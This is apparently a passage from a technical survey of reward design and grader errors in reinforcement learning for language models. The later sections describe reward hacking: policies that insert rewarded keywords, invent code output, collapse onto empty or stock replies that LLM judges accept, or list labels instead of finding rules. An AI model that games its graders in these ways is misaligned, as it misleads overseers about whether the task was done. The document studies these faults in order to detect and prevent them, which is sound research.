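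GRPO with this reward raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on 400 problems from 43.25% after supervised training to 67.50%. The share of responses that also passed every check on the code rose from 32.25% to 52.25%. But Liu and Xie don't report a run that rewards only the final answer, so it's unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from the step credit.

### Graded and binary rewards on the same data

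Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the most direct comparison in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 school mathematics questions and, separately, on 30,000 college questions from many subjects. The answer keys were free text, and those for the mathematics test averaged more than 30 words.

Su and colleagues compared binary and graded versions of a rule-based grader and a model-based grader. The binary rule-based grader gave 1 if the response contained the text of the reference answer. The graded version used word overlap, which is the number of distinct words the response and the reference answer share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The binary model-based grader judged whether the response matched the reference answer, and the graded version used the probability it gave to a match. They ran every version with three algorithms related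 to GRPO. The table gives accuracy in percent. The untrained model scored 43.4% and 15.0%.

| Grader and algorithm | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, graded | Many subjects, binary | Many subjects, graded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules, REINFORCE | 57.2 | 41.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| Rules, REINFORCE++ | 56.5 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 21.4 |
| Rules, RLOO | 58.5 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 16.6 |
| 72B model, REINFORCE | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
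| 72B model, REINFORCE++ | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| 72B model, RLOO | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| 7B model, REINFORCE | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| 7B model, REINFORCE++ | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| 7B model, RLOO | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

Rewarding word overlap produced worse results than the binary rule in all six comparisons, by 10 to 16 points in mathematics, and in one comparison the model scored lower than it had before training. Su and colleagues suggest that extra words lower the reward for correct answers. Overlap can also give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. If the reference answer is "She sold 72 clips altogether", the wrong answer "She sold 96 clips altogether" shares four of the six distinct words in the two sentences and earns 0.67, while the correct answer "72" earns 0.2.

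Using the grader's probability as the reward made almost no difference in mathematics. On the other subjects it raised accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points with two algorithms but lowered it by 0.1 and 1.5 points with REINFORCE++. The reward is the probability the grader assigns to the whole answer being right, rather than a measure of how much of it is right, which may explain why it helps where matches are harder to judge. The 72-billion-parameter model also marked the final tests, which could favour the model-based graders over the rule-based ones but should matter less when comparing the two versions of one grader.

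### Rewards for length

The format score in *Aryabhata 2* is meant to discourage endless reasoning as well as unexplained answers. Rastogi and colleagues calculate it from two parts. One depends on the length of the solution that the student sees:

- Fewer than 100 characters earn 0.
- From 100 to 249 characters earn 0.6.
- From 250 to 499 characters earn 0.8.
- 500 characters or more earn 1.

The other depends on ρ, the solution's share of the output, and equals ρ/0.3 when ρ is below 0.3, 1 when ρ is between 0.3 and 0.7, and (1 − ρ)/0.3 when ρ is above 0.7.

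A correct answer with a 90-character solution therefore scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. This breaks the rule that correct answers should score higher than wrong ones, but a tutor may reasonably consider a bare answer a failure. A correct 500-character solution scores 1 after 1,000 characters of reasoning and 0.17 after 9,500.

The policy can recover the lost reward by reasoning less or by padding the solution. After 9,500 characters of reasoning, a solution of about 4,100 characters would again earn full credit. The term also weakens training on problems that need long reasoning, because Rastogi and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct and earn 0.17 each, each has an advantage of about +0.13, instead of the +0.75 it would have if both earned 1.

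On recent entrance examinations, the trained model averaged 88.95% with 2,102 tokens per response, compared with 83.00% and 5,293 tokens for the model it started from. Rastogi and colleagues also limited responses to 4,000 tokens during training and don't report a run without the length term, so we can't tell how much that term contributed to these improvements.

### Responses that reach the length limit

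A response that reaches the token limit usually has no final answer, so a grader that checks only the final answer gives it zero. Training then makes the policy less likely to produce the reasoning in that response, even if the reasoning was sound and needed only more tokens to finish.

In 2025, DAPO popularised a length penalty that starts shortly before the token limit and grows linearly to 1 at the limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens and a penalty starting at 3,000, a response of 3,500 tokens would lose 0.5. DAPO gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer just within the limit still earns about 0, more than any wrong answer.

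The alternative is masking, which leaves truncated responses out of the update. DAPO also tested this and found that it made training more stable. Rastogi and colleagues later adopted masking so that their model would not learn from incomplete reasoning, but they don't compare it with a penalty or with zero reward. Masking suits a length limit chosen only to save memory. However, responses stuck in a loop also escape any penalty, so a designer who uses masking should track how often responses are truncated.

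## What happens to training when the grader is wrong?

Random grading errors mostly slow training down. Errors that consistently reward wrong answers with a recognisable feature, such as a keyword, are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce the feature instead of solving the problem. In one experiment, a model trained with an accurate grader scored 85.6%, while a copy trained with a grader that also rewarded a keyword scored 0.6%.

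### How random errors shrink the reward

Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, whatever the responses look like. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, J:

J = (1 − false-negative rate) − false-positive rate

If the policy solves the clip problem in a quarter of its attempts, the mean reward with this grader is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. Subtracting the mean leaves an average advantage of +0.525 for a correct answer and −0.175 for a wrong one. A perfect grader would give +0.75 and −0.25, so both advantages shrink by a factor of 0.7. The factor is the same at any success rate p, because the average advantages are J(1 − p) and −Jp, where J = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

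| False positives | False negatives | Correct earns | Wrong earns | J | Predicted effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | normal learning |
| 10% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | slower learning |
| 40% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | much slower learning |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no learning |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | no learning |
| 60% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | learns wrong answers |

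*Rate or Fate?*, a mathematical analysis of GRPO-style training, makes the same three predictions. When J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise mainly changes how long this takes. When J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the outcome also changed at J = 0.

The prediction that noise only slows training can fail when training penalises drift from the starting model, as many recipes do. Random errors shrink the reward but not the penalty, so the policy settles closer to where it started, and longer training may not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with such a penalty, a fixed training budget and no clipping, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

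### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

J weights the two kinds of error equally, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes their effects unequal. The table shows the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers in a large group. J is 0.5 in both of the last two columns.

| Policy's success rate | Accurate grader | 50% false positives | 50% false negatives |
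| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.50 | 1.02 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.29 | 1.01 |

False positives therefore do more harm than false negatives when the policy usually fails, and less when it usually succeeds. The experiments partly fit this. On the programming tasks from *Rate or Fate?*, where even training without grader errors reached only 20.8, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 14.6 with mostly false positives and 16.0 with mostly false negatives, both at J = 0.3.

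*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested random grader errors on an arithmetic task that is easy after training. OLMo3-7B reached 93.5% with an accurate grader, 87.4% when the grader accepted half of the wrong answers, and 80.0% when it rejected half of the correct ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the same two types of error gave 82.2% and 84.1% respectively, a small difference in the other direction. Egashira and colleagues conclude that moderate random noise hardly affects final performance, which fits their Qwen results better than the 13.5 points OLMo lost when the grader rejected correct answers.

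### Reversing 40% of the rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward noise training can tolerate. They picked a share of the mathematics questions at random and reversed the reward for every response to them. If the clip problem were one of these questions, the two correct responses, which reach 72, would get an advantage of −1.73, and the six wrong ones would get +0.58.

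When rewards are reversed on 40% of the questions, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% on MATH-500 to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with accurate rewards. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero. But Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed on only 30% of the questions. J was still 0.4, for which the theory predicts only slower learning.

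The Qwen result probably makes training look more tolerant of grading errors than it is. The model started at 5%, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning to give readable answers. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded typical phrases of step-by-step reasoning without checking the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B still peaked above 70%. It evidently needed little information about correctness to reach that score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) lists noisy rewards among the methods whose gains on Qwen2.5 do not transfer to Llama or OLMo. Shao and colleagues found the same for most of their spurious rewards.

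The effect of grading errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single responses. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming study in which reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by at most 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Groups with equal rewards may explain the difference. If all eight responses are wrong and the grader reverses every reward, the rewards are still equal, so the advantages stay at zero. If it reverses just one, that wrong response gets an advantage of +2.65. When 10% of individual rewards are reversed, 57% of all-wrong groups end up with unequal rewards.

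### Labels made from the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a much less reassuring conclusion. They took the supposedly incorrect labels that Shao and colleagues had used, which were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removed those that turned out to be correct, and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

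Training on wrong labels gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than training on correct labels. It did no better than rewarding any boxed answer. When Zhu and Kang varied the share of wrong labels, the average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The wrong labels are the answers that this model's mistakes tend to produce, so the grader's errors are not random. Suppose the answer key for the clip problem is 96. The grader rejects both correct responses and accepts two of the six wrong ones, so J for this question is 1 − 1 − 1/3 = −1/3. GRPO then trains the policy to overlook the word "half". The average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with correct ones, because the model reproduced its habitual mistakes more easily than it produced correct answers. Choosing the data by training reward would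 therefore have favored the wrong labels.

Labels that the model had no reason to produce did even more harm. When Zhu and Kang used random integers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its score before training. Hardly any response matches such a label, so J is close to zero and the theory predicts no learning. The decline may come from the rare matches, because a single accidental match in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, which reinforces whatever reasoning led to it.

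Gupta and Joshi attribute the two papers' different conclusions to the type of noise, since Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random and Zhu and Kang rewarded specific mistakes. That explains the mechanism, but the losses on MATH-500 are close at similar noise levels. Reversing rewards on 40% of the questions lowered the peak score of Lv and colleagues' model by 3.8 points, and 50% wrong labels lowered the score of Zhu and Kang's model by more than 3. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether a loss of this size is acceptable.

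Cleaning the labels also changed the earlier result less than the word "destructive" suggests. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training on incorrect labels raised scores by 5 points less than training on correct ones. After Zhu and Kang removed the labels that were correct by accident, the gap was 9 points, though their training settings were somewhat different.

Tests on real mistakes support careful labelling. Researchers checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on the originals. The correction took a lot of work, because one person had to propose each change and another had to verify it.

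### Correcting for known error rates

If a designer knows the error rates, the training rule can compensate for them. Cai and colleagues derived two ways of doing this. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

(r − false-positive rate) / J

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the corrected reward is 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14 for a rejected one. A correct answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would with a perfect grader. However, dividing by J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, can amplify the noise in the rewards. If the designer overestimates the rates as 20% and 30%, J falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and the noise grows.

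The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. With a rate of 20%, it multiplies the update for an accepted answer by +0.2 and for a rejected one by −0.8:

- A correct answer averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.
- A wrong answer averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7.

On average, training leaves correct answers alone and makes wrong ones less likely, which raises the share of correct answers. The average update has the same direction as with a perfect grader, and its size is again 0.7.

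Neither correction can be used to identify which verdicts were wrong. Both only shift and rescale two reward levels, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel them. Cai and colleagues therefore replace the usual advantages with the corrected numbers.

Two corrections for grader errors, called backward and forward, were tested on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with artificial errors that depended on the format of the response. The grader accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in risky ones. The model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.3% before training and 17.6% after training without a correction. Accuracy after training was 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction, about what the model reached with an ordinary rule-based grader.

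J was positive for both kinds of format, at 0.75 and 0.35, so the drop below the untrained score contradicts the simple theory. Part of the recovery may also be unrelated to error rates. The forward correction amounts to subtracting a fixed 0.8 from every reward instead of the group's mean, so even a group of eight rejected answers produces an update.

In practice, the designer has to estimate the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, the small grader model that catches wrongly rejected answers. Suppose the rules accept 400 answers and reject 600, and TinyV accepts 5 of the 60 rejected answers it sees. At that rate, about 50 of the 600 rejected answers are correct, so the rules reject 50 of 450 correct answers, or 11%. With real rule-based grading, the forward correction with this estimate raised the average scores of four models by 1.4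 to 2.4 points. TinyV's own false positives would inflate the estimate, but the forward correction still worked with moderate errors in the rate.

Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction did not consistently improve on plain GRPO when the labels themselves were wrong, even with the true noise rates. This held for both their artificial labels and the real database errors. The correction assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, but a wrong label makes the grader accept one particular mistake every time.

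### Errors that a policy can trigger

Real graders rarely err at random. A program that rejects 12/36 when the key is 1/3 will do so every time, and Xin points out that a correction for such errors has to account for their pattern as well as their rate. A policy can learn to avoid this systematic false negative by writing 1/3, but it can also learn to cause systematic false positives by giving wrong answers that the grader accepts.

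Egashira and colleagues compared such patterns by training models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, a task that a program can grade perfectly. They added one fault at a time to the perfect grader and trained each model for 500 steps using DAPO, with four responses per question. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on 500 new questions scored by the perfect grader.

| Fault in the training grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
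| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the key | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the key | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The systematic false negative did almost no lasting harm because the models stopped using the marker. Egashira and colleagues tested a more extreme case, a grader that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

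False positives can teach the policy to exploit the grader. Suppose one of the six wrong responses to the clip problem contains the rewarded keyword. The grader accepts that response and the two that reach 72, and each gets an advantage of +1.29, so the policy learns to use the keyword as well as the arithmetic. Later, seven of the eight responses may contain the keyword and earn 1. The eighth also earns 1 if it is correct, but if it is wrong, its advantage is −2.65. A response without the keyword can never earn more than one with it. Once every response contains the keyword, all rewards are equal and learning stops.

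How well the policy can still solve problems at that point depends on what it tends to write alongside the keyword. The models trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start and then worked through the sum normally. The models trained with "python" wrote code that they couldn't run and invented its output. Rewarding "python" reinforced this bad method, which steadily replaced working through the sum.

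Accepting near-misses stops learning in the same way. When the grader accepted answers within a set tolerance of the key, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Accepting near-misses on only one side of the key halves the range of wrong answers that pass, but it was worse than accepting both sides because it pushes the policy towards overestimates or underestimates. A model that can already do most of the task is even more sensitive to a loose tolerance. Training made Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct worse at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.01%.

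These faults are artificial and the task is simple, but the pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Why some triggers are ignored

A false positive can't distort training unless the policy produces the output that triggers it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" in this task, so rewarding the word had no effect on the model.

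To study less extreme cases, Egashira and colleagues rewarded different three-word phrases. For each phrase, they calculated a conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would get from a perfect grader. If two of the eight responses to the clip problem contain a phrase, and one of those two is correct, the phrase's conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2 ≈ +0.58. If both are wrong, it is −0.58. The table shows four of the phrases.

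| Rewarded phrase | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A common phrase with a negative value destroyed performance, as the model ended up repeating the prompt. Phrases with positive values spread along with correct work, then stopped progress. A rare phrase with a negative value disappeared, and the model learned almost as well as with a perfect grader.

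Egashira and colleagues attribute the last case to correct grading not reinforcing the phrase. That can't be the whole reason, since the faulty grader gave full reward to every response with the phrase. The policy probably produced the phrase too rarely at first. Only about 22% of groups of four responses would contain it, compared with 42% for "reason step by". By the time the phrase could have spread, correct answers were receiving just as much reward.

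How often the grader rewards the trigger also matters. When it rewarded "python" only half of the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that number depends only on the perfect grader, so it doesn't change with how often the faulty one rewards the keyword. Comparing average rewards explains the result better. A wrong answer with the keyword averages 0.5, and an ordinary attempt averages more once the policy solves over half of the problems.

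The other results fit this comparison. When the keyword worked 80% of the time, Qwen headed towards collapse but recovered after about step 100. Its accuracy with a perfect grader is 85.6%, just above the keyword's success rate. When the keyword always works, answering correctly can't earn more reward than using the keyword, however accurate the model is.

### Exploits in ordinary graders

The faults in the next examples were unintended. In a study by Helff and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, the task was to find a logical rule that explains some labelled examples. A problem might show ten trains, five of them going east, and the rule might be that trains with a red carriage go east. The grader checked only whether a response labelled the ten trains correctly, so a response could pass by listing the five eastbound trains without finding any rule.

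Models trained with RLVR used this shortcut on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The training reward and true performance began to diverge at about step 250. The grader, a deterministic program, checked the labels correctly, but correct labels don't prove that the model found a rule.

Huang and colleagues found that a grader's better accuracy on fixed responses doesn't ensure better training. Fine-tuning a generative grader, which writes out its verdict, made it more accurate on a fixed dataset, but the policy learned to exploit it, and the reward diverged from true accuracy near step 450. A discriminative grader, which returns only a score, remained reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that in tests with simple artificial patterns, generative graders accepted bad responses in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative graders remained robust.

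However, a grader that accepts some wrong answers does not always teach the model to produce more of them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming problems whose published tests accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi reported that these tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The amount of undeserved reward did not grow over 800 steps. A wrong program usually needs a different mistake to pass each problem's tests, so the model may have had no single pattern to learn.

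### Policies that stop answering

Some language models used as graders will accept a response that contains no answer, such as a single symbol or a conventional opening phrase, so the same response can be marked correct on any question. Gupta and Joshi report average false-positive rates for such responses of 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, 66.8% with Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% with GPT-4o. These are older models, and larger judges were not reliably less vulnerable.

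A grader that accepts the same short output in place of a solution to any question has close to the worst possible fault for training. In one training run that the survey describes, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase. In another study, where the judge gave only a yes or no verdict, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty responses. The other five runs used the same judge, so chance seems to decide whether the policy finds the fault early enough.

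A low error rate in an audit offers little protection against a policy that learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. A judge that accepts a few in every hundred empty answers can still have a low error rate on ordinary responses, because they are almost never empty. During training, the policy changes the mix of responses the judge has to grade, and empty ones can become common. A simple program can reject empty responses before the judge sees them, but it won't catch stock phrases that the judge also wrongly accepts.

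### Comparing the reward with true accuracy

A designer can detect grader errors by regularly checking a sample of the policy's responses with a second, stricter grader that isn't used to compute the reward. The stricter grader might be a slower model, a set of harder tests or a person. If the training reward keeps rising while the stricter grader's scores stall or fall, the policy is probably exploiting the first grader.

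The average reward can match the true accuracy even when the grader makes errors. If the errors are random, the average reward is the false-positive rate plus J times the true accuracy, where J is one minus the sum of the two error rates. With 10% false positives, 20% false negatives and a true accuracy of one third, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.7/3 = 1/3, the same as the true accuracy, yet the grader misjudges 13% of the responses. The designer should therefore check the grader's verdicts against the correct ones response by response, and track the two error rates separately, at the start of training and again later.

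The gap also doesn't measure how much the model was harmed. The leaky programming tests produced a gap of about 8 points without harming the model. A strict grader that uses the same answer key as the first grader will not detect errors in that key, so some of the reference answers in the sample need independent checking.

For the logic tasks, Gupta and Joshi describe a more specific check that grades each response on a version of the task with the same structure but different names. A response that gives a real rule still passes after the renaming, but one that only lists the original names fails. Using this check as the training reward kept the gap near zero, but the check works only for tasks that a program can rewrite this way.

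### Adding a better grader to the reward

A strict grader that is too slow for every response can still supply some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty grader with the perfect one. When the faulty grader rewarded near-misses or "Certainly", using the perfect grader on one step in ten restored most of the progress. When the faulty grader rewarded "python", one step in ten only delayed the collapse, and they had to use the perfect grader on every second step to prevent it.

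Even when a perfect grader scored some of the training steps, the policy usually kept producing the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct work, which satisfied both graders. Every response then earned the same reward on the faulty grader's steps, so the policy learned almost entirely from the perfect grader's steps. Mixing the two graders therefore costs more than the accurate grading alone, because the faulty grader's steps are mostly wasted.

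Hybrid grading raised scores by 2.3 points in Huang and colleagues' work and increased training time by 25.7%. The policy can still exploit the judge's faults, because the rules pass every empty or stock response on to the judge. One variation uses a second model, which scores reasoning steps, only when every response in a group has failed. Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided the exploitation that occurred when the same model supplied the whole reward. The restriction presumably helps because the policy can't gain from the model's faults on questions that the policy sometimes solves.

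The most direct evidence supports training the judge to reject known attacks. In the study with the yes-or-no judge, fine-tuning it on these attacks cut average false positives per run from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives across two datasets. But when the researchers searched for new attacks on the improved judges, they found some that worked 8.75% to 31% of the time. The experiment used one pairing of policy and judge, so a designer who changes either would have to repeat the search.
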